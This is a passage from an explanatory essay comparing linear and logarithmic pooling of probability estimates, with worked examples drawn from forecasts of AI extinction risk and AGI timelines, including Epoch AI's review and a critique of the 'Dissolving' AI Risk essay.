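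*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example with two weather forecasters. One gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other gives 75%, 5% and 20%. As odds, these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. The geometric means are 15:3:2, so the logarithmic pool is 75%, 15% and 10%. The linear pool is 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%.

The same thesis interprets a logarithmic pool as an average of evidence. If all the sources started from the same prior and then saw different evidence, each source's log odds are the prior log odds plus the strength of its evidence. Averaging the sources' log odds therefore gives the belief of someone who started from that prior and saw evidence of average strength. If the common prior behind the three invented estimates was 1% (log odds of −4.595), the sources' evidence had strengths of −0.92, +1.65 and +3.21. The average is +1.31, which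 moves the prior to −3.28, or 3.6%. Any other common prior would give the same answer, so the pool can be calculated without knowing the prior.

Averaging evidence can also waste some of it. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, imagine two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin's bias. One then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The logarithmic pool of their beliefs is what either would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, although between them they have seen 100 heads in 200, the same proportion from twice as much data.

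### Very low estimates and zeros

The two rules differ most when one estimate is tiny. The table shows what happens when the lowest or highest of the invented estimates changes.

| Estimates | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, 5%, 20% | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.004%, 5%, 20% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| 0%, 5%, 20% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 0.4%, 5%, 40% | 15.1% | 4.9% |

Cutting the reference-class estimate from 0.4% to 0.004% divides its odds by about 100. Because the estimate has a weight of one third, the logarithmic pool's odds fall by a factor of about 4.6, the cube root of 100. The linear pool hardly changes, because the reference class contributed only 0.13 percentage points to it. Doubling the highest estimate nearly doubles the linear pool but raises the logarithmic pool by only about a third.

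If one source gives a probability of 0%, the logarithmic pool is also 0%, because the log odds of zero are minus infinity. The exception is when another source gives 100%, which leaves the pool undefined. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) encountered the problem of zeros in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, when they combined the judgments of eight experts on the American steel industry. They point out that logarithmic pooling rules out any value that a single expert considers impossible, whereas linear pooling keeps any value that at least one expert considers plausible. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, avoid the problem by defining the logarithmic pool only for sources that give every outcome a nonzero probability.

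This matters for base rates, because the raw frequency of inventions ending humanity is zero. If the forecaster replaces the zero with a small number, the pool depends on which number they pick. With 0.01% the pool of the three estimates is 1.1%, and with 0.0001% it is 0.24%. The result changes more than fourfold, although nobody can measure the difference between the two replacements.

Forecasters sometimes want a pool that is sensitive to low estimates. In another of Neyman's examples, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and assigns it a probability of 0.04% and each of the others 49.98%. A second person does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The logarithmic pool gives that bed 94.6%, while the linear pool gives it 49.98%.

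An extreme probability does not always come from strong evidence, though. Mennen's blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who forecast 20 tosses of a coin. One considers every sequence equally likely, which gives each a probability of about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert presumably has a reason for such a surprising claim, but the logarithmic pool for that sequence is only 0.03%, while the linear pool is 5%.

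A commenter on the post replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The linear pool is about one in 100, which would wrongly suggest that the tickets are worth buying, while the logarithmic pool is about one in 20 million. Another commenter gave a case with the same numbers in which the linear pool is closer to the truth. Ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine base their estimates on the length of the sequence, but the tenth looks it up and finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. A forecaster cannot tell from the numbers alone which case applies, so no formula that uses only the numbers can be right in both.

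### Sums of exclusive outcomes

Mennen's main argument for linear pooling concerns outcomes that exclude one another. Exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and three experts give these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Separate logarithmic pools | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

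For A, the experts' odds are 1:1, 1:3 and 1:3. Their geometric mean is about 1:2.1, a probability of 32.5%. The calculation is the same for B and C, so the three probabilities add up to only 97.4%, although one of the outcomes must happen. Pooling the experts' probabilities for "A or B" directly gives 67.5%, but adding the pooled probabilities for A and B gives 65%.

Commenters suggested rescaling the three results so that they add up to 100%. The logarithmic formula for many outcomes already does this and gives each outcome a third. Mennen replied that the probability of A then depends on which questions the experts were asked. It is 32.5% if they answer only about A, and 33.3% if they also answer about B and C. Asking about B and C can never lower the probability of A, whatever the experts say. Anyone who uses the rule can therefore predict that the extra questions will not lower the estimate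 and may well raise it. A rational forecaster should not be able to predict this about their own future beliefs.

The rejoinder is correct because the geometric means of the parts of an outcome never add up to more than the geometric mean of the whole. Splitting the alternatives to A therefore shrinks the total that the rule scales up to 100%, which increases A's share. Splitting A itself lowers its pooled probability.

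In Mennen's example the difference is less than one percentage point, but it can be larger for AI risk. Suppose the three invented sources keep the same totals but divide extinction into two routes, as follows.

| Outcome by 2100 | Reference class | Survey | Threat model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after people lose control of AI | 0.1% | 4% | 19% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
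| Extinction through deliberate misuse of AI | 0.3% | 1% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| No extinction from AI | 99.6% | 95% | 80% | 91.5% | 97.2% |

The linear pool still gives a total extinction risk of 8.5%. The logarithmic pool's total falls from 3.6% to 2.8%, although no source's estimate of the total has changed, because the sources disagree about how extinction would happen. The logarithmic total would fall further if there were more routes to extinction and more disagreement about them.

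The logarithmic pool lacks a property that statisticians call marginalization. A rule has this property if merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) give an example in *Opinion Pooling*. One forecaster gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives them 1/3 and 1/6, so both think there is a 50% chance of no rain. If the logarithmic pool uses only "rain" and "no rain", it keeps the 50%. If it uses all three outcomes, the chance of no rain becomes 51.5%, even though both forecasters said 50%.

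Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that marginalization is equivalent to eventwise independence, the property that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the sources' probabilities for that event. The linear pool has this property, but the logarithmic pool lacks it when there are three or more outcomes, because the constant c depends on the sources' probabilities for all of them.

Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for eventwise independence. It lets a group divide a complicated problem into separate questions and settle them one at a time. It also prevents whoever sets the agenda from manipulating the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail. But they see no reason why the pooled probability of an artificial combination such as "snow or wind" should depend only on people's views on that combination, when they also have views on snow and on wind.

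A forecaster who cares about a single yes-or-no question may not need the property. The standard theory assumes that anyone who forecasts two events also wants a pooled probability for "one or the other". Dietrich and List drop that assumption in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, noting that someone might care about rain and about a rise in interest rates without caring about "rain or a rise in interest rates". For AI risk the combinations usually matter, because a government wants the total risk as well as the risk from each route. Anyone using the logarithmic pool should at least fix the list of outcomes before seeing the estimates, and publish the list with the result.

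### Updating on shared evidence

The logarithmic pool has an advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose we update all three invented estimates on evidence that is four times as probable if AI will cause extinction as it is otherwise. This multiplies the odds of each by 4, which raises the reference-class estimate from 0.4% to 1.6%, the survey estimate from 5% to 17.4%, and the threat-model estimate from 20% to 50%.

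The linear pool of these updated estimates is 23.0%. But pooling the old estimates first gives 8.5%, and updating that figure on the same evidence gives 27.0%. The logarithmic pool gives 13.1% in either order. Updating adds 1.386 to the log odds of every source, and because the weights add up to 1, the average log odds rise by the same amount.

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian, a term from a 1964 report by Albert Madansky, if pooling before updating on evidence gives the same result as pooling afterward. Christian Genest showed in 1984 that logarithmic pools have this property. Madansky proved that linear pools generally lack it. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that with two sources, the order matters for a linear pool unless one source has all the weight, the sources already agreed on the probability of the evidence, or they agree on the probability of the event given the evidence.

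Dietrich and List worry that when the order of pooling and updating matters, someone could influence a group's conclusion by choosing when to reveal information. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of a company board whose product has injured people, and whose liability depends on how probable it thought the injuries were. A court that used linear pooling could reach different verdicts depending on whether it pooled the directors' opinions before or after updating them on the evidence they had all seen.

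External Bayesianity applies only when everyone agrees on the strength of the evidence, even if they started from different priors. AI forecasters often disagree about that strength. When an AI system passes a difficult test, one forecaster may treat the result as strong evidence of danger and another as almost irrelevant. They then multiply their odds by different amounts, so there is no single update to apply to the pooled estimate.

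Mennen has also objected to the property itself. New evidence shows which sources had expected it, and those sources should count for more afterwards. A rule that keeps the same weights doesn't use that information. Elkin and Pettigrew make the same point with an example about horse racing. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she very probably lost. They are equally expert, so they start with equal weights. Then they both read that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better track record, so it seems natural to trust him more about today's race.

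For linear pools, a theorem from Howard Raiffa's 1968 book on decision analysis gives the exact change in weights. Each source's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave the evidence, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. If Daniel had given Sugar's win 80% and Fang had given it 20%, their weights would go from 50:50 to 80:20.

For the invented estimates, this accounts for the whole gap between 23.0% and 27.0%. The evidence was four times as probable if extinction is coming as if it is not, so a source's extinction probability p implies a probability for the evidence proportional to 1 + 3p. This factor is 1.012 for the reference class, 1.15 for the survey and 1.6 for the threat model, so their weights change from a third each to 26.9%, 30.6% and 42.5%. With these weights, the linear pool of the updated estimates is 27.0%, the same as pooling before updating.

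The objection shows that a good rule need not be externally Bayesian. Dietrich and List note that the weights in an externally Bayesian rule can depend on the sources' opinions, but only if a shared update to those opinions leaves the weights unchanged. This condition rules out the adjustment that seems to be needed in the horse race.

But the objection gives little support to linear pooling as people usually practice it. An organization that repeats its survey every year and averages the answers with equal weights also discards what the year's events showed about the respondents. In the example, it would report 23.0%, whereas properly updating its earlier average would give 27.0%. A logarithmic pool with fixed weights loses the same information about the sources, but it at least matches its own earlier result once that result is updated. Linear pooling uses the information only if someone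 changes the weights after each piece of shared evidence, which requires knowing how probable each source had considered that evidence.

### Why no rule has every property

Genest and James Zidek published the first comprehensive review of the subject in 1986, and Dietrich and List still recommend it as the classic one. By then, mathematicians had shown that the attractive properties conflict with one another. Two theorems together explain this conflict.

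When there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that have eventwise independence and preserve unanimity, meaning that if all the sources agree on everything, the pool agrees with them. János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved this in 1980, and McConway proved it in 1981. Suppose the pooled probability of any event is some function D of the sources' probabilities for that event. If events A and B cannot both happen, each source's probability for "A or B" is the sum of its probabilities for A and for B. The pooled probabilities must add up in the same way, so D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y), where x and y are the lists of the sources' probabilities for A and for B. The only functions with this property whose values stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums. To preserve unanimity, the weights must add up to 1.

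The other theorem, Madansky's, shows that a linear pool is externally Bayesian in every case only if one source has all the weight. A rule that preserves unanimity, has eventwise independence and uses more than one source must be linear, so it cannot be externally Bayesian. Changing the logarithmic pool to pass Mennen's test would make it linear.

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
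| Agrees with the sources when they agree on everything | yes | yes |
| Agrees with the sources on any single event they agree on | yes | only with two outcomes |
| Marginalization and eventwise independence | yes | only with two outcomes |
| Externally Bayesian with fixed weights | no | yes |
| Works when a source gives a zero | yes | one zero decides the result |

The theorem also rules out giving each source more weight on the events for which it is most reliable. Suppose a forecaster relies entirely on the threat model for loss of control (19%), on the reference class for misuse (0.3%) and on the survey for no extinction (95%). These probabilities add up to 114.3%. Less extreme weights cause smaller errors of the same kind.

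Neither rule reliably preserves judgments of independence. Suppose two people's threat models have the same two steps, which both people treat as independent. One gives each step 80%, so the probability of both happening is 64%. The other gives each step 20%, for a total of 4%. The linear pool of the totals is 34%, but pooling each step linearly gives 50%, and multiplying those results gives 25%. The steps are no longer independent under the linear pool, because learning that one has happened is a reason to believe the more pessimistic model. The logarithmic pool of the two totals is 21%. Pooling all four combinations of the steps happening or not happening logarithmically gives 25% and keeps the steps independent, but Dietrich and List report that the rule cannot preserve independence in general.

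They also doubt that a pool should always preserve independence, since two events can look independent by accident. As with medians, pooling the steps of threat models can give a different answer from pooling their totals, so a forecaster has to decide which to pool before starting.

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure for representing a group's opinions, but not as a way of tracking the evidence. That seems too strong, because if exactly one of several models is right and nobody knows which, ordinary probability theory requires a linear pool, with each model weighted by its probability of being right. Their case for the logarithmic pool is also incomplete by their own account. Some rules with changing weights also preserve unanimity and are externally Bayesian, so singling out the logarithmic pool takes extra technical assumptions, which Dietrich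 and List do not find compelling in themselves.

### Scoring rules and pooling rules

A different argument starts from how people grade forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As defined here, both scores are better when lower, and both are proper, which means forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe.

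Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, matched each proper scoring rule with a pooling rule. The Brier score goes with the linear pool, and the log score with the logarithmic pool. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a subject has forecasts of 10% and 50% from two equally trusted experts. They could pick an expert at random and copy the forecast, and their expected score would be the average of the experts' scores. The table compares this average with the score from reporting the matching pool.

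| Score and strategy | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, random expert | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Brier score, linear pool of 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Log score, random expert | 1.498 | 0.399 |
| Log score, logarithmic pool of 25% | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Whether or not the event happens, reporting 30% improves on a random expert by 0.04 under the Brier score, and reporting 25% does so by about 0.11 under the log score. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement under the same score. Raising or lowering the forecast would increase the improvement for one outcome and reduce it for the other, so the guaranteed improvement is largest when the two are equal.

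This also explains why each score leads to a different average. The two improvements are equal when the gap between the "yes" score and the "no" score for the pool equals the experts' average gap. For a forecast of x, the gap under the Brier score is (1 − x)² − x² = 1 − 2x, so matching the average gap means averaging the probabilities. Under the log score, the gap is −ln(x/(1 − x)), which is minus the log odds, so matching it means averaging the log odds.

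Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice of score as a value judgment about which differences between probabilities matter. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under the log score but nearly the same under the Brier score. It makes sense to apply the same judgment when pooling. For a risk such as human extinction, the difference between 1% and 0.1% could decide whether expensive precautions are worthwhile. That doesn't necessarily favor the logarithmic pool because, as Mennen points out, the benefit of a precaution usually depends on the probability itself and not on its logarithm. If one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%, the possibility that the first is right accounts for almost all of the expected harm, and the linear pool reflects that.

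The guarantee also covers only the worst-case improvement over copying a random source, so it does not show which pool will be more accurate on real questions. For the three invented estimates, the logarithmic pool of 3.6% improves the log score by 0.056 whether or not extinction happens. The linear pool of 8.5% improves it by 0.91 if extinction happens and by only 0.004 if it does not. Someone who puts the probability of extinction above about 5.7% would therefore expect a better log score from the linear pool, even though the logarithmic pool has the stronger guarantee.

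## Rival models or separate evidence

Both pooling formulas use only the probabilities and their weights, but the right calculation depends on how the estimates relate to one another. They may come from rival models, of which only one can be right, or from people who have seen different evidence. One estimate may be a starting point that another should modify. Or each may be someone's final judgment based on everything they know, including other people's opinions. Depending on the assumptions, the three invented estimates of 0.4%, 5% and 20% can combine to anything from 0.005% to 77%.

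### When exactly one model is right

Suppose a forecaster believes that exactly one of several models is right but doesn't know which. The law of total probability then gives a linear pool:

P(extinction) = P(M₁) × P(extinction | M₁) + … + P(Mₙ) × P(extinction | Mₙ)

Here M₁ is the claim that the first model is right, and so on, so each weight is the forecaster's confidence in a model. *Average probabilities, not log odds* applies the same reasoning to experts. If one expert has well-calibrated probabilities that use all the available information, someone who can't tell which expert that is should take the simple average of all the experts' probabilities.

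A forecaster who is 50% confident in the reference class, 30% in the survey and 20% in the threat model gets a combined estimate of 0.2% + 1.5% + 4% = 5.7%. The threat model contributes 70% of this total, even though the forecaster thinks it is probably wrong. That is reasonable, because a one-in-five chance of facing a 20% risk is by itself a 4% risk.

The logarithmic pool gives the wrong answer in this situation. If a fair coin decides whether a player enters a game with a 40% chance of losing or one with a 0.4% chance, the player's overall chance of losing is 20.2%. The logarithmic pool of the two figures is 4.9%, and a bookmaker who set odds by it would lose money on average.

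The forecaster also has to average the models' probabilities of the event in question, rather than intermediate quantities such as annual risk. Suppose one model implies an extinction risk of 1% a year and its rival 0.01% a year, and the forecaster is equally confident in each. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, these give cumulative risks of 52.5% and 0.7%, which average 26.6%. Averaging the annual risks first gives 0.505% a year, or 31.2% by 2100. That is too high because it ignores that each year without a catastrophe makes the lower-risk model more likely to be right.

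Two threat models can be rivals in this sense if, for example, one assumes that developers would notice an AI system escaping their control in time to stop it and the other assumes they wouldn't. A reference class and a threat model are not natural rivals, because the reference class's 0.4% could be an accurate frequency for past cases while the threat model's 20% is a reasonable conclusion from the particular facts about AI. They become rivals only if the forecaster turns them into competing claims about the world, such as "AI will turn out like earlier inventions" and "AI will be an exception."

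### Allowing for a faulty model

The weights add up to 100% only if one of the models is right, and all of them could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for disasters that are very unlikely but would be very costly. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result assumes that the expert's argument is sound. The argument can fail because of a flaw in the theory, a flaw in the model or a mistake in the calculation. The full probability is therefore:

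P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

When the calculated risk is tiny, the second term can be much larger than the first. Ord and colleagues concluded that the risks from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, were larger than the official estimates.

Suppose the argument behind the 0.4% reference-class estimate has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 2% if it were. The corrected estimate is 0.4% × 0.9 + 2% × 0.1 = 0.56%. The table shows how the same correction changes lower estimates, and how it changes the logarithmic pool of each with the other two invented estimates, 5% and 20%.

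| Estimate if the argument is sound | Corrected estimate | Logarithmic pool without the correction | Logarithmic pool with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.56% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.004% | 0.204% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 2.9% |

The correction prevents a single tiny estimate, or even a zero, from determining the result. It also limits very high estimates. Under the same assumptions, an estimate of 99.99% falls to 90.2%.

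The corrected estimate now depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, which the forecaster can't get from the argument itself. If the forecaster chose 0.2% instead of 2% for that risk, the lowest possible corrected estimate would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. Still, that choice is easier to debate openly than a replacement for zero that has no reasoning behind it.

### When sources have separate evidence

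Now suppose that all the sources started from the same prior and then each saw different evidence. If the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both when the event will happen and when it won't, their likelihood ratios multiply. Each source's likelihood ratio is its own odds divided by the prior odds. For two sources:

combined odds = prior odds × (odds₁ / prior odds) × (odds₂ / prior odds)

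*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with two experts who both say 25%. If they started at 50%, each has found 3-to-1 evidence against the event. Together that is 9 to 1, so the combined probability is 10%. If they started at 10%, each has found 3-to-1 evidence in favor, and the combined probability is 50%.

| Common prior | Each expert's likelihood ratio | Combined probability |
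|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/3 | 10% |
| 25% | 1 | 25% |
| 10% | 3 | 50% |

The linear and logarithmic pools are both 25% in every row. An average always lies within the range of its inputs, but separate pieces of evidence that point the same way should move the answer beyond that range. In log odds, the logarithmic pool averages the evidence, while this calculation adds it.

Adding evidence makes the result very sensitive to the prior. For the three invented estimates, a forecaster who assumed independent evidence would get these results:

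| Common prior | Combined probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 77% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 5% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0.005% |

With a prior of 0.4%, the reference class provides no evidence, and the survey and threat model are both strong evidence of danger. With a prior of 50%, all three are evidence of safety. Multiplying the three sources' odds without mentioning a prior is the same as assuming a prior of 50%.

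Dietrich and List call multiplying people's probabilities "multiplicative pooling". They argue that it suits people who hold private information, and that logarithmic pooling suits people who hold the same information but interpret it differently. Discussion can move a group from the first situation to the second, because members tell each other what they know. After months of argument, the participants in the 2022 tournament presumably had much more information in common than at the start, so multiplying their final estimates would have made little sense.

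Forecasters of AI risk rarely satisfy the conditions for multiplying, because they have no agreed prior and read many of the same papers. But averaging isn't automatically the cautious choice. If two groups with entirely different evidence each moved from 1% to 5%, the combined estimate would be 21.5%, and reporting the average of 5% would discard half of what they had learned.

Independence is also easy to misjudge. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* described two people who each draw a large sample from the same urn and find that about a quarter of the balls are black. Both estimate a 25% chance of drawing a black ball, and that is still the right estimate after they share their results, whatever they believed at the start. The post's author replied that their evidence isn't independent, because each could expect the other to find about the same share.

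### The base rate as a prior

A forecaster can often start from a base rate and update it using a threat model, because the threat model describes what is different about AI.

Bayes' theorem requires new evidence to be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which multiplies the prior odds. A prior of 0.4% is odds of 1 to 249, so a likelihood ratio of 10 gives odds of 10 to 249, or 3.9%.

The threat model's 20% can't replace that ratio, because it is a probability of extinction, while the ratio measures the strength of the evidence. Calculating the ratio from the 20% also requires the modeler's starting probability.

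| Modeler's starting probability | Likelihood ratio implied by 20% | Result of applying that ratio to 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 62 | 20% |
| 5% | 4.75 | 1.9% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.1% |

The same threat model could therefore justify raising the base rate fiftyfold or cutting it by three quarters. Most modelers who multiply the probabilities of steps never state a starting probability, so readers can't tell which row applies.

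A forecaster can estimate the ratio by treating the existence of a detailed and convincing threat model as the evidence. The forecaster asks how often specialists would produce such a model for a technology that will destroy humanity, and how often for one that won't. If they would produce one nearly always in the first case and one time in ten in the second, the ratio is about 10.

This approach also limits the ratio. The frequency for fatal technologies can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed one divided by the frequency for harmless ones. Moving from 0.4% to 20% requires a ratio of 62, which is possible only if at most one harmless technology in 62 attracted an equally convincing threat model. Past technological alarms offer some evidence about that frequency, although people will disagree about which were equally convincing. Someone who has checked the threat model's steps knows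 more than that it exists, and could justify a different ratio. But they shouldn't count facts about AI that they already used to choose the reference class.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a more basic objection, close to Yudkowsky's, that no suitable base rate exists. It argues that the main uncertainties are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths provide no evidence about either.

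A bad prior still distorts the estimate after an update. Averaging across all of Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave 3.75% with the arithmetic mean and 0.032% with the geometric mean. Updating by a likelihood ratio of 10 raises these to 28% and 0.32%, which still differ by a factor of almost 90. The objection is a good reason to distrust any single result of this method. But forecasters who drop the base rate still need a prior, and if they rely on a threat model alone, they leave that prior unstated.

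Kahneman and Tversky proposed a different way to combine the two views, intended for quantities such as sales. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate, then moves it toward the average of the reference class. The weaker the correlation between such estimates and outcomes (usually between 0 and 1), the further the estimate moves. Suppose similar novels sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000, and the correlation is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

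With a correlation of 0.5, the same procedure would turn the base rate of 0.4% and the threat model's 20% into 10.2%, or 3.1% if applied to the log odds. The 20% enters the calculation directly here because the forecaster treats it as an imperfect guess at the answer. The result always lies between the two inputs, and the procedure is a linear pool, or a logarithmic pool if applied to log odds, with the correlation as the threat model's weight. Publishers can calculate that correlation from past books, but nobody can calculate it for estimates of human extinction, so the weight there is a judgment.

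### When each estimate is a final judgment

An all-things-considered estimate is what someone believes after also taking other people's views into account. A forecaster who reports one has usually considered several models already, so treating each forecaster as a rival model makes little sense. The forecasters have also seen much of the same information, so their estimates are not separate evidence, and neither of the earlier derivations applies.

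Many forecasters use the logarithmic pool by default for such estimates. They cite its record on questions with known answers, which a later section covers, and its external Bayesian property. They also argue that it makes better use of what specialists know because it is sensitive to extreme estimates.

In the discussion under *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a commenter simulated experts forecasting an event whose probability starts at 50% and moves up or down as information arrives. Each expert sees the probability once, at a random time, and reports it. Later experts know everything the earlier ones knew and more, but nobody knows who looked last. Later reports tend to be more extreme, so it helps to give extreme reports more influence, as averaging log odds does. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The post's author accepted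 the example after some argument, and the commenter called all such theoretical models weak evidence at best.

The starting point of 50% matters. Suppose one expert still reports 50% and a better-informed one has moved to 90%. The right answer is 90%, and the logarithmic pool of 75% is closer to it than the linear pool of 70%. Now suppose the starting point is 1%, and the better-informed expert has moved to 20% while the other still reports 1%. The right answer is 20%, and the linear pool of 10.5% is closer to it than the logarithmic pool of 4.8%. This example shows that a very low estimate can come from someone who has learned nothing new. It doesn't show that the linear pool is better for rare events in general, because better-informed experts will often move down from 1% as well.

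Another commenter suggested averaging probabilities for decisions and log odds for scored forecasts. The post's author replied that a proper scoring rule rewards the same probability that a person should use for bets. That seems right, since nobody should hold two different probabilities for one event. It also makes the choice between averages harder to avoid. Someone who would pay for a precaution at any risk above 5% would buy it on the linear pool's 8.5% but not on the logarithmic pool's 3.6%. No derivation settles which pool to use for final judgments, and the case for the logarithmic pool depends mostly on its track record.

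### Epoch AI's review of AI timelines

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for AGI and transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) and combined them in two ways. It treated explicit models as competing sets of assumptions and pooled them linearly, but treated the forecasts of people and groups as final judgments and averaged their log odds.

Eight staff members set the weights by judging how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this question. The table gives the average weights.

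| Forecast | Treated as | Weight | Chance of arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's comparison with the human brain | model | 0.50 | 47% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | model | 0.28 | 11% |
| Past changes in the mode of economic growth | model | 0.16 | 8% |
| Rate of major discoveries in AI | model | 0.03 | 8% |
| Computer emulation of a human brain | model | 0.03 | 25% |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | judgment | 0.40 | 60% |
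| Metaculus, a forecasting website | judgment | 0.23 | 63% |
| Cotra's personal forecast | judgment | 0.17 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky's personal forecast | judgment | 0.12 | 44% |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | judgment | 0.08 | 40% |

Pooling the models produced a 27% chance of arrival by 2050 and a median arrival year of 2089, while pooling the judgments produced a 57% chance and a median of 2045. Forecasters have since moved toward earlier dates, but the method is still a useful example.

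Epoch AI fitted a curve to each forecast before pooling, so its 27% differs slightly from a direct calculation. Applying the weights to the models' 2050 figures gives 29% with the linear rule and 24% with the logarithmic rule. For the judgments, both rules give 57%, because the forecasts are close together and not extreme.

The review warns that the models' combined timeline depends on the weights and even more on the pooling rule. For 2050, though, the weights matter more. With the linear rule, the staff member who put the most weight on Cotra's model would get about 41%, and the one who put the least would get about 16%.

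The assumption that the models are rivals is also questionable. Davidson's model is meant as a prior, so it can be sound even if Cotra's model is right, and a forecaster could update it on the evidence in Cotra's. The brain-emulation model estimates when brain emulation will arrive, which could happen in addition to the kind of AI in Cotra's model. If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one arrives by 2050 would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%, which is higher than either estimate alone (47% and 25%). As Epoch AI notes, progress on the two is probably related, so 60% isn't a serious forecast, but averaging the two estimates is also wrong when they describe two routes to the same outcome.

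The review reports results for models and judgments separately instead of merging them. That was sensible, because the people making the judgments had probably seen some of the models.

### The dispute over "Dissolving" AI risk

The choice of average made a bigger difference in Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund. The fund, a charitable one that has since closed, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI risk. Its central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if people develop AGI, and it gave 3% as an example of a figure that would make it change direction. Bates estimated a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

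Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for conditional probabilities of six steps based on Carlsmith's premises. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. A program then picked one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The technique comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have found no sign of alien civilizations. About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The logarithmic pool of the results is 1.6%, and their simple average is 9.65%, well above the fund's 3% threshold.

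Critics said the essay should have used the simple average. The essay describes its 5,000 results as worlds that people might be living in, and concludes that a low-risk world is more likely than not. If exactly one of these worlds is real, then, as in the coin game, the overall risk is the simple average, 9.65%.

Bates argues that the spread of results matters more than any average, and compares relying on the average to selling trousers with 1.97 legs, the average number per person. The comparison doesn't work for probabilities because an average risk can be someone's actual risk, even though no customer has 1.97 legs. A person with an even chance of facing a 1% risk or a 19% risk faces a 10% risk overall. The spread is still useful because it shows how much a forecaster could learn by studying the most uncertain steps.

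The logarithmic pool is easier to defend if the survey answers are opinions and not possible worlds. But then the essay shouldn't have mixed different people's answers. Suppose one respondent gives 30% for every step and another gives 95%. Their totals are 0.07% and 73.5%, which average 36.8%. Random mixtures of their answers average only 6.0%, because most mixtures include at least a few low answers. Mixing treats a person's optimism about one step as unrelated to their optimism about the next.

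The table shows how much this matters for the real survey.

| Calculation | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mix different people's answers, multiply, then pool | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then pool | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Pool the answers to each step, then multiply | about 10% | 18.7% |

The bottom-left figure follows from the top-left one, because the average product of independent random draws equals the product of their averages. In the right-hand column, the order of the operations changes the result more than tenfold. The logarithmic pool gives extra influence to answers near 100% for the individual steps, where most answers were above 50%, and to answers near zero for the multiplied totals, most of which are low.

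The 1.6% figure is hard to justify on either reading of the survey. If the results represent possible worlds, the linear pool gives 9.65%, or 17.3% without the mixing. If they represent people's opinions, the logarithmic pool of each person's own total gives 2.3%, which is still below the fund's threshold.

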